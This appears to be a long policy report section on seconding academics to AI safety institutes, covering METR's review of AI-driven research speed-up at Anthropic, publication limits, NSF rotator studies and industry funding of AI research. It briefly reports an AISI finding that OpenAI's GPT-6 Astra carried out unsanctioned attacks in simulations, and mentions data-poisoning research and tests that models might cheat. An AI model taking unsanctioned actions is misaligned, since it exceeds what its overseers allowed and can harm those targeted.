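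METR's larger investigation at Anthropic is the best recent evidence on both sides. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave them data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

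nostalgebraist, an outsider using public data, offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. He pointed out that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's had done so only in late 2025. He suggested that Anthropic was perhaps getting the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. The timing of OpenAI's speedup fits Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which dates an industry-wide acceleration to April 2024 and links it loosely to reasoning models.

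This is a good objection, and a careful professor could have made it without having trained a model. Settling it, however, requires the company's internal records. METR, which had seen them, accepted that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but still thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

Outsiders cannot fully check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

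METR doesn't train frontier models, so the investigation is some evidence that access matters more than training experience. The evidence is imperfect, though, because METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR has years of practice evaluating companies' models. METR also admitted that its understanding of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information. Someone who had run the same kind of training might have asked for the right data sooner.

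Some of METR's most useful criticism has needed no inside experience. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it objected that a staff survey had too few respondents, imprecise questions and poor framing, and that people are bad at estimating what it asked them to estimate. Any competent survey researcher with access to the survey could have found these faults.

On balance, access to models and records matters more than training experience for most of an institute's work, since even the most experienced tester can do little without it. Experience matters most for elicitation that involves further training, for investigating why a model behaves as it does, and for assessing what a company reports about its own research. An institute can probably manage these tasks with a few people who have trained frontier models, provided they are there when the work arrives.

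### AISI's count of years

The British institute tried early on to measure this kind of experience by adding up its team's years of it. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the first frontier AI researcher in its department, had three years. When the team's total passed 50, the Frontier AI Taskforce suggested that it might serve as a metric of the state's capacity in frontier AI. The total reached 150 years in November 2023 and 168 in January 2024, when Hogarth called it the institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator).

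Hogarth didn't define frontier experience in either report. The 2023 report mentioned researchers from companies, but also from two nonprofits, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, and from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. None of these three trains frontier models, so the count apparently included people who had studied such models without building one.

The institute had recruited 23 technical researchers by February 2024. If the 168 years belonged only to them, they averaged more than seven each. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that first showed what very large language models could do, was then less than four years old. So either the figure covered a larger group or "frontier" included a good deal of earlier machine-learning research. A professor's years in a university laboratory may well have counted.

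The measure also leaves out how recent the experience is and what the person did. Ten years of work on image recognition would add more to the total than two years spent running reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and a professor available two days a week may have counted as much as a full-time engineer. Biologists and security specialists may have added nothing to the total. If time at the institute counted, the total would also rise without recruitment, because 23 people would add nearly four years every two months, about a fifth of the increase between November and January.

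The figure made sense as a recruiting message, since good researchers want to work with others like them. An institute's managers would find it more useful to know how many staff have trained or fine-tuned a large model in the past two years, and how many days a week those staff work.

### Government compute

One remedy is for governments to give academics the computing power they lack. The Frontier AI Taskforce wanted its researchers to have the resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. It worked with the data science team in Downing Street to provide compute for fine-tuning models and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside them. Britain has since opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol for researchers across the country. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives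 academics computing time from government agencies and companies.

Even Isambard-AI would need nearly two months, running nothing else, to complete one training run of 10^25 operations. A government is unlikely to allow that just to give professors experience, and they would still be using public methods. Much smaller runs are more realistic. A run of 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the size, would take the 64-chip cluster four or five days and Isambard-AI a little over an hour. That is enough for serious experiments in fine-tuning an open model or rewarding it for completing tasks, which are the parts of training closest to elicitation.

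Public compute can therefore help a professor keep up their technical skills, though it can't make them a frontier engineer. It would be particularly useful before an assignment, when they need to learn the tools, and afterwards, when they lose access to the institute's machines.

### Colleagues from the companies

Teams that mix academics with people from industry are quicker. AISI had such a team in early 2024, when Irving, who had worked at Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI, was a research director alongside Gal and Summerfield. Summerfield had himself collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. Many professors have had similar contacts through collaborations or former students, so a university job is only a rough guide to what someone knows about industry.

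An institute can also draw on the experience of contractors and advisers. In 2023 the taskforce worked with Trail of Bits, a security firm, on a project led by Heidy Khlaaf, who had run the safety evaluation of Codex while working at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, joined the taskforce's advisory board.

Experience of training frontier models goes out of date quickly. If METR is right about the pace at Anthropic, someone who left a developer a year ago has missed about as much progress as used to take two years. Former employees usually also have to keep their old company's secrets, so they can use their general judgment but can't freely explain how its latest model works. An institute that relies on them has to keep recruiting, as AISI must now that Irving and Leung have left their full-time posts.

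### Access agreements

Access agreements can bring professors closer to frontier training without a career change. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. More recent arrangements cover more than finished models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning.

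Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators from several organisations inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises them access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law to require this of every frontier developer, with bank supervision as a possible model, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio in *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026).

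For a professor on a two-year assignment, a few months inside a developer as an evaluator might be the best training available. The professor would see how the staff respond when a run goes wrong, which experiments the staff abandon and how seriously they take their own warnings. The institute would have to arrange the placement on terms that let the professor report back to it in full. Otherwise, the professor might be unable to tell colleagues why a result was worrying.

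The dispute over METR's evidence shows how much depends on such terms. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment, and the company declined because the material could help other developers. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Byrne asked again for a copy in confidence. He argued that a reason not to publish the assessment was not a reason to withhold it from a committee that scrutinises the industry, and gave the company a week to reply.

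## Can they publish their work, and what does the assignment do to their careers?

Professors at the British institute can publish much of their work, but not everything they learn. Those at the US institute currently have much less assurance that they can publish. The best evidence on what happens after an assignment comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), whose returning professors helped colleagues win sizeable grants. The NSF evidence is thinner on the professors' own careers, and it may not apply to institutes that test AI models.

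### Why papers matter

An American assistant professor usually has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent post. The university asks outside experts to assess the candidate's research, and they can only assess work they can read. Grant panels also look at recent papers. Doctoral students need papers even more than their supervisors do, because a student whose best work is in unpublished government files has little to show an employer.

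Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at a few annual conferences with fixed deadlines. If a government office clears a paper a week after the deadline, the researchers can still post it online, but they may wait months for another chance at the formal acceptance that tenure committees count. A confidential briefing that persuades a minister to act might do more good than the paper, but the institute's director could only write to the committee that the candidate had done important work, without saying what it was.

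### What professors may not publish

Classification is the strictest limit. Governments classify information whose release could harm national security, and disclosing it can be a crime. In the United States, people cleared for the most sensitive intelligence also agree to submit later writing on related subjects for government review for the rest of their lives, even if they hold the clearance for only a year. These rules could affect professors at CAISI. Its official task is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the agreements it signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

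Pre-publication review is milder but affects far more people. NIST's own scientists put their manuscripts through an internal editorial review before submitting them to journals. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) announced that it would publish "a select portion" of its results but withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It would also keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. Reviewing its first year that November, it repeated that it could not release everything because the results often contained sensitive material.

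The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, has a similar line: "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives." The agenda leaves out details of AISI's work on dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could help someone make either a weapon or a medicine. These statements don't specify how long clearance takes or who settles disagreements. Anyone negotiating a secondment should get both points in writing, along with the right to publish work begun at the university.

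Professors also have to respect the confidentiality that developers expect in return for pre-deployment testing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none. A paper on such a model could reveal a company's plans or show an attacker what the model can do without its protections. NIST's announcement contains no terms on publication, so a professor would have to ask to see the agreements.

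The British government has published one of its agreements with a developer. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) promises AISI priority access to the company's frontier models and commits both sides to joint safety research. It lasts 36 months, isn't legally binding and has no clause on publication. Google DeepMind (2025) said the research partnership includes joint reports and publications, as well as shared models and data. That suits a professor who wants papers, but the company will be a co-author of some of them. The company can also stop sharing its models, which gives AISI a reason to be tactful about what it publishes.

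Professors at the US institute may not be free even to describe the procedure they work under. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration has since refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

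### AISI's publication record

AISI has become more open about which models it tests. Its first results, published in May 2024, covered five models from major companies but identified them only by color code names (Tech.eu, *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results*, 2024), so outsiders could not compare the findings with their own tests. By the end of that year, AISI and its US counterpart had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

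The first public overview was the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency, public trust and better-informed debate as the reasons for publishing it.

Between January and 26 October 2026, AISI published 41 posts on its blog, *Updates on AISI's work*. Only six had a title or summary that named a model AISI had tested. The others mostly covered research methods, software, partnerships and findings about models in general. Developers would probably not have welcomed some of the six, such as a September post reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI has published bad news about companies it depends on for access, although outsiders cannot tell what it has held back.

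AISI researchers also publish in venues that universities value. Besides the persuasion study in *Science*, they had several papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. One, according to the institute, exposed limits in defences against people retraining a commercial model for harmful purposes. Another, written with the nonprofit EleutherAI, found that removing harmful material from the training data could make a model ten times more resistant to such retraining than safeguards added later. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, also listed a study with Anthropic of how small amounts of corrupted data can affect a model, which he called the largest of its kind. Any of these would help an academic's case for promotion.

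The American record is thinner. CAISI contributed to the joint evaluations of 2024, and in July 2026 it and AISI published a preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. No confidentiality agreement restricted CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model. The Associated Press reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing research.

### How the wish to publish affects testing

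A researcher who needs to publish papers has a personal reason to push for openness, which also benefits the public. Ministers may cite an institute's findings to justify a new law or reassure people about a model. If the method is public, an outsider can repeat the test and perhaps show that the claim was wrong. AISI has helped by releasing Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, and by sharing other tools since. In October 2026 it published an investigation of the July incident in its own cyber tests.

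It's hard to know how much of this openness comes from the academics. Government scientists with no university post may want to publish just as much, and AISI needs a public reputation to recruit. People who have served say little about it in public. On the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, Yarin Gal praises the chance to have "true impact" and Geoffrey Irving praises the mix of technical, policy and civil service colleagues. Neither mentions papers, but endorsements chosen for a recruitment page are weak evidence of what either man had to give up.

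The wish to publish can also distort the work. Conferences reward new ideas, whereas officials often need someone to rerun an old test on a new model under the same conditions. Early on, AISI repeated a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, which found that image generators reproduce stereotypes. It used the same prompts on a newer and wider range of models. The pictures had improved but the bias remained. In some cases the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly people who were not white. This result would help an official decide whether the problem had gone away, but a leading conference would be unlikely to accept it. AISI reported it as a case study in a policy document.

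Secret testing is worse still for an academic because it produces no paper. AISI's blog gives a rough idea of how much publishable output depends on the subject. Most posts have a topic label. At least five since 2024 are labelled human influence, which covers persuasion and how people respond to chatbots. Only two, both from 26 October 2026, are labelled chemistry and biology. They concern specialised biological models and tools that their makers had published, not dangerous information that an unreleased chatbot might provide. A biologist seeking promotion would have a reason to choose persuasion over chemistry and biology.

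Secrecy alone could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that AISI has neglected biology. Beaumont lists new chemical and biological tests, as well as work with OpenAI and Anthropic that found dozens of weaknesses in their biological safeguards. The researchers who did this work got less public credit for it. The distortion would show up in which teams people apply to and how long they stay, but AISI has published no figures on either.

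Journal publication can also delay the release of findings. *Science* published the persuasion paper seven months after the final experiments. AISI could have briefed ministers in the meantime, but some journals restrict publicity before publication, and authors may be reluctant to circulate results that a rival could use. AISI took six days to produce its post on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, which it put on its website without outside reviewers, who might have asked for more runs.

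The conflict is part of the job AISI advertises. On its careers page, AISI asks for people who drop work that doesn't affect decisions, but it also offers "freedom to pursue research bets" and conference funding. Managers can reduce the conflict by giving routine and secret tests mainly to permanent staff and letting visiting academics work on methods. Some of AISI's methods papers grew out of routine testing. In 2026 it released optstop, a tool that saves compute by repeating a test only where the results are still uncertain, and which is new enough to interest other researchers. However, permanent staff may resent doing the dull work while visitors publish the papers.

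### What NSF professors brought home

Two studies by largely the same researchers examined what happens at a university when a professor returns from a temporary post at the NSF. People in these posts, called rotators, run the peer review of grant proposals and often decide which ones to fund.

Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, in *Learning by Seconding* (2019), asked whether rotators' colleagues won more NSF money after the rotator returned. They got the names of 778 rotators through a freedom of information request, then focused on those who had served for up to two years between 2004 and 2009. They could build full histories for colleagues in 37 departments. They excluded colleagues who had won NSF money in the five years before the rotator left, because they needed advice less.

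The comparison group was similar academics, also without recent NSF money, in departments without a returning rotator. In the main analysis, the researchers looked for departments in the same field with a similar size and citation record, then for similar individuals within them, which gave them 431 people. They compared each group's NSF funding in the five years before the assignment with the five years after it, a method called difference-in-differences.

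Both groups started at zero by design. Over the next five years, the rotators' colleagues raised an average of $201,505 each and the comparison group $69,169, a gap of $132,336. After adjusting for seniority, publications and other differences, the researchers estimated the effect at $138,367, twice the comparison group's average. Most of the gain came in the second and third years after the rotator returned. It was larger for colleagues who worked on topics similar to the rotator's and when the rotator had been at the university longer.

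Kolympiris and colleagues found no sign that former rotators used their connections to get others funded. Grants to rotators' colleagues led to about as many papers and citations as other NSF grants. In interviews, rotators described reading drafts, explaining rejections and pointing colleagues to programmes they had overlooked. Six of the ten colleagues without earlier NSF money said the rotator had helped them, while the five who already had grants said they hadn't needed help. The average gain across a whole department would therefore be smaller than $138,000 per person.

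The matching was also imperfect. The groups' averages were close, but matching lowered the main sample's score only from 0.83 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 means that two groups have identical mixes of characteristics and 1 means that they don't overlap at all. A department that sends someone to the NSF may differ from others in ways that a list of publications doesn't capture.

Hoenen and Kolympiris dealt with this problem more thoroughly in *The value of insiders as mentors* (2020). They followed 210 new assistant professors in 64 departments whose rotators returned between 2009 and 2011, and compared them with three other groups.

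| Comparison group | People | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| New professors in departments with a rotator who didn't overlap with the rotator after the return | 25 | That some departments are simply better at winning grants |
| New professors elsewhere who had the same doctoral supervisor and graduated within two years | 104 | That the rotators' departments hired better-trained people |
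| New professors in a similar department at the same university | 60 | That the university itself gave more help with grants |

The new professors who overlapped with a returned rotator raised about $200,000 more from the NSF over the first two years, nearly half the size of an average first NSF grant. The gain was similar against all three comparison groups, though smaller against people with the same supervisor. The effect then faded. New professors who arrived a year after the rotator's return gained less from their first year of overlap than those already there, which suggests the rotator's knowledge was going out of date.

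The rotators mainly helped their young colleagues win modest grants. These colleagues were 57% more likely to win a grant above $250,000 but no more likely to win one above $1 million, a pattern Hoenen and Kolympiris call a "go-safe" approach. They also rated each rotator's helpfulness from the acknowledgments in dissertations the rotator had supervised. Young colleagues of the most helpful 10% of rotators raised about $1.14 million in five years, compared with $684,000 for young colleagues of the other rotators. This fits with mentoring explaining the gains, although helpful supervisors may simply work in better-funded laboratories.

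### Why an AI institute may be different

Rotators return to their universities knowing how the NSF chooses its grants, which can help their colleagues apply. An AI institute has far less money to give out. The NSF funds about 12,000 proposals a year, while AISI's Alignment Project has funded about 60 in total, at an average of roughly £450,000 each. A professor returning from AISI could help colleagues apply in the next round, but there would be few grants available.

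A professor back from an AI institute would know about tests, models and companies. The professor could pass on useful knowledge, such as how to design an evaluation that a model can't easily cheat or which questions officials can't answer, but not a developer's secrets or classified findings. The most useful advice might also be the hardest to give, because a supervisor who has seen a secret test fail can't easily warn a student off the same idea without revealing why.

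The NSF advice lost most of its value within about two years, and knowledge of particular AI models goes out of date even faster. Knowledge of how an institute makes decisions probably lasts longer. The professor may also be able to place students in government jobs, a benefit that neither NSF study measured because both counted only grants.

Both studies also measured gains to colleagues, not what happened to the rotators after they returned. Kolympiris and colleagues found that rotators published an average of 8.6 articles in the five years before joining the NSF, compared with 23.2 for their colleagues, although before that the rotators had published slightly more. The slowdown came before the assignment, so government work didn't cause it. Perhaps some professors go to Washington when their research is already slowing, or after taking on administrative work. Anyone who compared rotators'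 later publications with those of other professors could blame the NSF for a decline that had already started.

### Students, teaching and the tenure clock

The assignment is hardest on the professor's doctoral students. An American doctorate takes five or six years, so a two-year absence can cover more than a third of it. The professor can keep supervising by video or on one day a week, and a colleague can become joint supervisor, but neither arrangement fully replaces someone who can look at a failed experiment the same afternoon. Students also depend on their supervisor's grants, which is a serious problem when the supervisor is an NSF rotator, because rotators can't apply to the NSF while they work there and face limits on applying elsewhere.

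A rotator who wins a three-year grant just before a two-year assignment has 12 months of funding left on returning. The NSF aims to decide on proposals within about six months, so the rotator has about six months to write the next one and no time to resubmit if it is rejected. An AI institute may not impose the same ban on submitting proposals, but a professor who spends two years testing models will probably write fewer of them anyway.

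The NSF tries to limit the damage to the careers of researchers on temporary assignment, whom it calls rotators. It reimburses their universities for salary and benefits through a grant, according to its *Rotator Program*, and has a scheme that lets rotators continue some of their own research during the assignment. An AI institute could copy this by reserving, say, one day a week for the professor's students and writing that into the agreement. AISI's 2024 research posts required at least four days a week, which would just have allowed this.

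In AI, a department may have money for teaching cover and still not find a replacement. It can usually find someone to teach introductory programming, but a person who can teach an advanced course on large models could often earn much more at a company. If the department finds nobody suitable, colleagues take on the extra teaching or the university cancels the course. Those colleagues may then be less willing to approve the next request for leave.

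The risk is greatest for professors without tenure. Universities commonly judge an assistant professor at the start of the sixth year, on about five years of work, so a two-year assignment would leave only three years of ordinary research. Many universities will pause the tenure clock during leave, but some may not for government service, and outside reviewers may still notice the gap. The candidate should get the pause confirmed in writing before signing, because a new head of department may not honour an informal agreement.

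Many American universities also limit leave to two consecutive years, so a professor may have to resign from one of the two jobs well before the four-year maximum on an IPA assignment. Professors who take a sabbatical usually have to return and teach for a period afterwards, which can rule out going straight from a sabbatical into a longer government post.

British academics have no American-style tenure clock, and a secondment can count in their favour. The Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that helps decide how much research money each university receives, gave a quarter of its marks in 2021 to the effects research had outside universities. A professor whose published research changed how the government tests AI could give the department a strong case. A secret briefing would be much harder to use as evidence.

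Senior professors can absorb these losses most easily. The NSF rotators in the 2019 study had held their doctorates for an average of 21 years when they started, and almost all NSF rotators return to their old universities. AI institutes also want younger academics, who still run experiments themselves but have the most to lose from two years without papers.

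## How much university AI research do AI companies pay for, and does the money change it?

Professors who return to a university after two years in government have to start raising money again. In AI, some of the most likely donors are the companies whose models they have just been testing. About a tenth of the papers at leading AI conferences acknowledge company funding, and the share that received it is almost certainly higher. In a study of four elite universities, more than half of the AI professors whose funding was known had taken company money. It is much less clear whether the money changes what they find.

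### What companies give, and how it ties the researcher

| Form | What the researcher gets | How it can tie the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Money for an agreed project | The company helps choose the topic, expects reports and may ask to see papers early |
| Unrestricted gift | Money for the laboratory, with no set project | No formal duties, but the company decides whether to give again |
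| Compute or model credits | Use of the company's chips or models | The laboratory builds its experiments around one company's products |
| Consulting | A personal fee | A confidentiality agreement, and income that the company can stop |
| Part-time company post | A salary, often shares, and inside access | An employee's duties, and often company review of papers |
| Equity in a start-up | Shares that may become valuable | The shares can lose value if a test or a new rule hurts the firm |
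| Students' internships and jobs | Nothing directly | Students' prospects depend partly on the company's goodwill |

An unrestricted gift has the fewest conditions, but it can still create dependence. A professor who pays two doctoral students from a gift has to find the money elsewhere if the company doesn't renew it. Ethics law mostly deals with shares and current pay, so it may not cover this kind of pressure.

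Credits matter because most academics have no other way to pay for large experiments. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) reports that 85% of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' 2024 survey had no budget for cloud computing. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) points out that a donated chip can run any model, while a credit works only on the issuing company's platform.

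The terms can also be vague. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten schemes that offer academics credits, accounts or computing time, six of them run by frontier developers. Six of the ten, not necessarily the same six, did not state how long access would last, so a laboratory could plan a year of experiments on a model and lose access halfway through. Lavinda also led a team that won 25 accounts, but 18 days after she asked the university to approve their use, she had no decision. Announcements such as Anthropic's offer of 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists therefore show how much access companies offer, not how much academics use.

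Professors may notice their ties to AI companies most through their students' careers. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (*Science*, 2023) that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A professor who has never taken company money may still have former students at Google or OpenAI and current students who hope to work there.

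### How common the ties are

The best-known count is by Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and counted money from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money from these companies. Among those working on AI, 48 of 83 (58%) had. These are rich and famous departments, so the share elsewhere is probably lower.

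Company funding looks less common when counting papers instead of professors, because one company grant makes a professor "funded" even if most of that professor's papers had other sponsors. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied the funding acknowledgments in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of papers acknowledged company funding and 51% acknowledged only public or nonprofit funders. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022.

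University researchers work with company staff more often than they take company money. Ahmed and colleagues found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. More than a third of the 2024 papers had an author with a company affiliation. Over the whole period, fewer than 3% of papers came from companies alone, so most papers with a company-affiliated author were collaborations.

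Trišović and Sivaloganathan's figures seem to conflict with this. They studied 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited a large AI model, and found that the share of computer science papers with a company co-author fell from 19.2% before 2023 to 9.1% afterwards. This is probably because their sample covers papers from anywhere, and the number of papers using these models has roughly tripled. Many of the newcomers have no contact with the companies, while the most prestigious conferences still attract company researchers. An institute looking for well-known academics will mostly recruit people who publish at those conferences.

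In the sample, 940 papers, under 1%, acknowledged cloud or model credits. That seems low for a field so short of compute, and some authors may not mention the credits they receive.

The data on professors' personal income from AI companies are much weaker. No recent count shows how many machine-learning professors consult for these companies, hold their shares or work for them part-time. The nearest figure for part-time posts covers all of science. A 2021 study of 22 million articles, summarised by Bosten and Kleinberg, found that fewer than 5% of authors with more than one affiliation combined a university with a company.

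Research on social media gives some idea of how many industry ties are missing from published articles. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could have identified only 20% from the articles themselves. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' disclosure rules covered.

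Even that search was incomplete, because when the researchers compared academic editors' CVs with public records of company funding, the records showed only 14% of the years in which the editors had received it. If company funding is similarly underreported in AI, the 10% that Gnewuch and Ruas found could be far too low, though AI authors may acknowledge funding more or less often.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that company ties were concentrated among prominent researchers. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had ties, but nearly all those who wrote six or more of the articles did. A government that appoints the most prominent academics would therefore tend to appoint people with company ties, at least in that field.

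### What funded papers do differently

Company-funded papers differ most clearly from others in citations. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data for 2018 to 2022, the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funders and 10 for papers with no funder.

Their other citation figures exaggerate the gap. They report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funders. These percentages are each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. That ratio tends to fall as a group grows, which favors the company-funded group because it was by far the smallest. They also interpret a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations as meaning that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct share is the square of the correlation,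 which is less than 2%.

Differences in subject matter were small. In company-funded papers, 77% of citations went to the ten fields those papers cited most, compared with 75% for papers with other funders and 72% for unfunded papers. Company-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than other papers cited them, but the tendency to cite papers with the same type of funding was even stronger among publicly funded and unfunded papers.

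Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that about 82% of papers with no identified funding relied mainly on a model that anyone can download. Papers acknowledging company credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to do so, after adjusting for field, year and other funding. Adjusting for model size as well halved this gap, since the largest models are often closed. In the papers with complete information on authors' countries, the gap shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant.

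Credits may steer some researchers towards the donor's products, but the effect is modest and uncertain. It could still matter to an institute, because a laboratory that works mostly with one company's models will know those models best.

None of these studies compares the conclusions of funded and unfunded AI papers, though the conclusions would matter most to a company or to a minister reading a safety assessment.

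### Influence or selection

Funded and unfunded papers can differ even if the money doesn't influence researchers. Companies tend to fund productive researchers who already work on subjects of interest to the companies and who would probably have been cited more anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that company ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation and rarer in research on how the platforms work. They could not tell whether the ties had changed researchers' interests or companies had supported people who already preferred the safer topic.

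A company's choice of whom to fund can still distort a field, even if every researcher is honest. Suppose 100 laboratories study whether a type of model is safe, and each publishes two papers a year. Half use methods that usually find problems, and the other half use methods that usually don't. If a company funds the second half and doubles its output, the share of papers using methods that usually find no problems rises from one half to two-thirds.

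An institute hiring from this field would meet more candidates from the second half, because that half had published more. Asking candidates whether a company had ever pressed them to change a result would not help, since all of them could truthfully answer no. The institute would do better to choose people who use different methods.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which set up a research council in the 1950s. Its managers refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive or smoking was dangerous, and most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The industry then cited its funding as proof of social responsibility.

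The comparison with tobacco firms shows how a company can shape a field of research without falsifying anything, but it is weak evidence about AI companies' motives. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco firms' internal reasoning, whereas Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies have similar intentions. They argue that the incentives distort research whether or not anyone intends it.

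### What medicine has measured

In medical research, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), which Bosten and Kleinberg cite as a warning to AI researchers, combined studies that compared drug and device research with and without industry sponsorship. Sponsored studies reached conclusions favourable to the sponsor 34% more often than unsponsored ones, with a 95% interval from 19% to 51%. At that rate, if 60 of 100 unsponsored trials favoured a drug, about 80 of 100 sponsored trials would. The sponsored trials did not score worse on standard quality checks, and were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the treatment.

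The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI research in general. Drug companies often design the trials they pay for, while most machine-learning papers propose a method and don't assess the sponsor's product. A professor on assignment to an AI institute receives a government salary and tests models under the institute's control, with colleagues who can rerun the tests.

Bias probably arises in AI testing in much the same way as in drug trials. A sound drug trial can favour its sponsor if it compares the new drug with a weak alternative, or if nobody publishes the disappointing trials. AI testers make similar choices when they decide how many attempts a model gets or how hard to work on the prompts. For example, AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens led it to understate what recent models could do, although it had a good reason for the limit. A tester who wanted a model to look harmless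 could set a low limit and still follow the published method exactly. An institute can guard against this by having someone without ties to the developer decide how much effort goes into drawing out the model's abilities.

### What the ties bring

Company ties can also make academics better at their work. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers with a company co-author were 2.7 percentage points more likely to modify or build on a large model, after controlling for funding, credits and model size. They suggest that company researchers bring practical know-how that money and chips don't provide, though these researchers may just prefer to join such projects. In other sciences, according to *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks* (2026), some studies found that academics who worked with industry published more, while others found that commercial work reduced their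 output.

A professor with a collaborator at Google DeepMind may be more useful to an institute than an equally able one with no such contacts, because knowledge of frontier models goes out of date quickly. An institute that refused everyone who had ever taken company money would lose more than half of the AI professors in Abdalla and Abdalla's sample.

Knowledge of a company and financial dependence on it don't always go together. A professor who spent a year at a developer and kept no shares has most of the knowledge and little financial reason to please the company. A professor whose laboratory receives a gift from a developer every year may have learned almost nothing from the donor and still fear losing the money. The second professor is the greater worry for an institute, although a list of past employers would make the first look worse.

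Some research can also be done without company support. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used about $70 of access to commercial models, paid for by a Swiss public grant. The paper's disclosure form covers company funding, free compute or model access, past jobs at AI companies, shares in them and relatives who work for them. An institute could ask a prospective assignee about the same things.

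### AISI's Alignment Project

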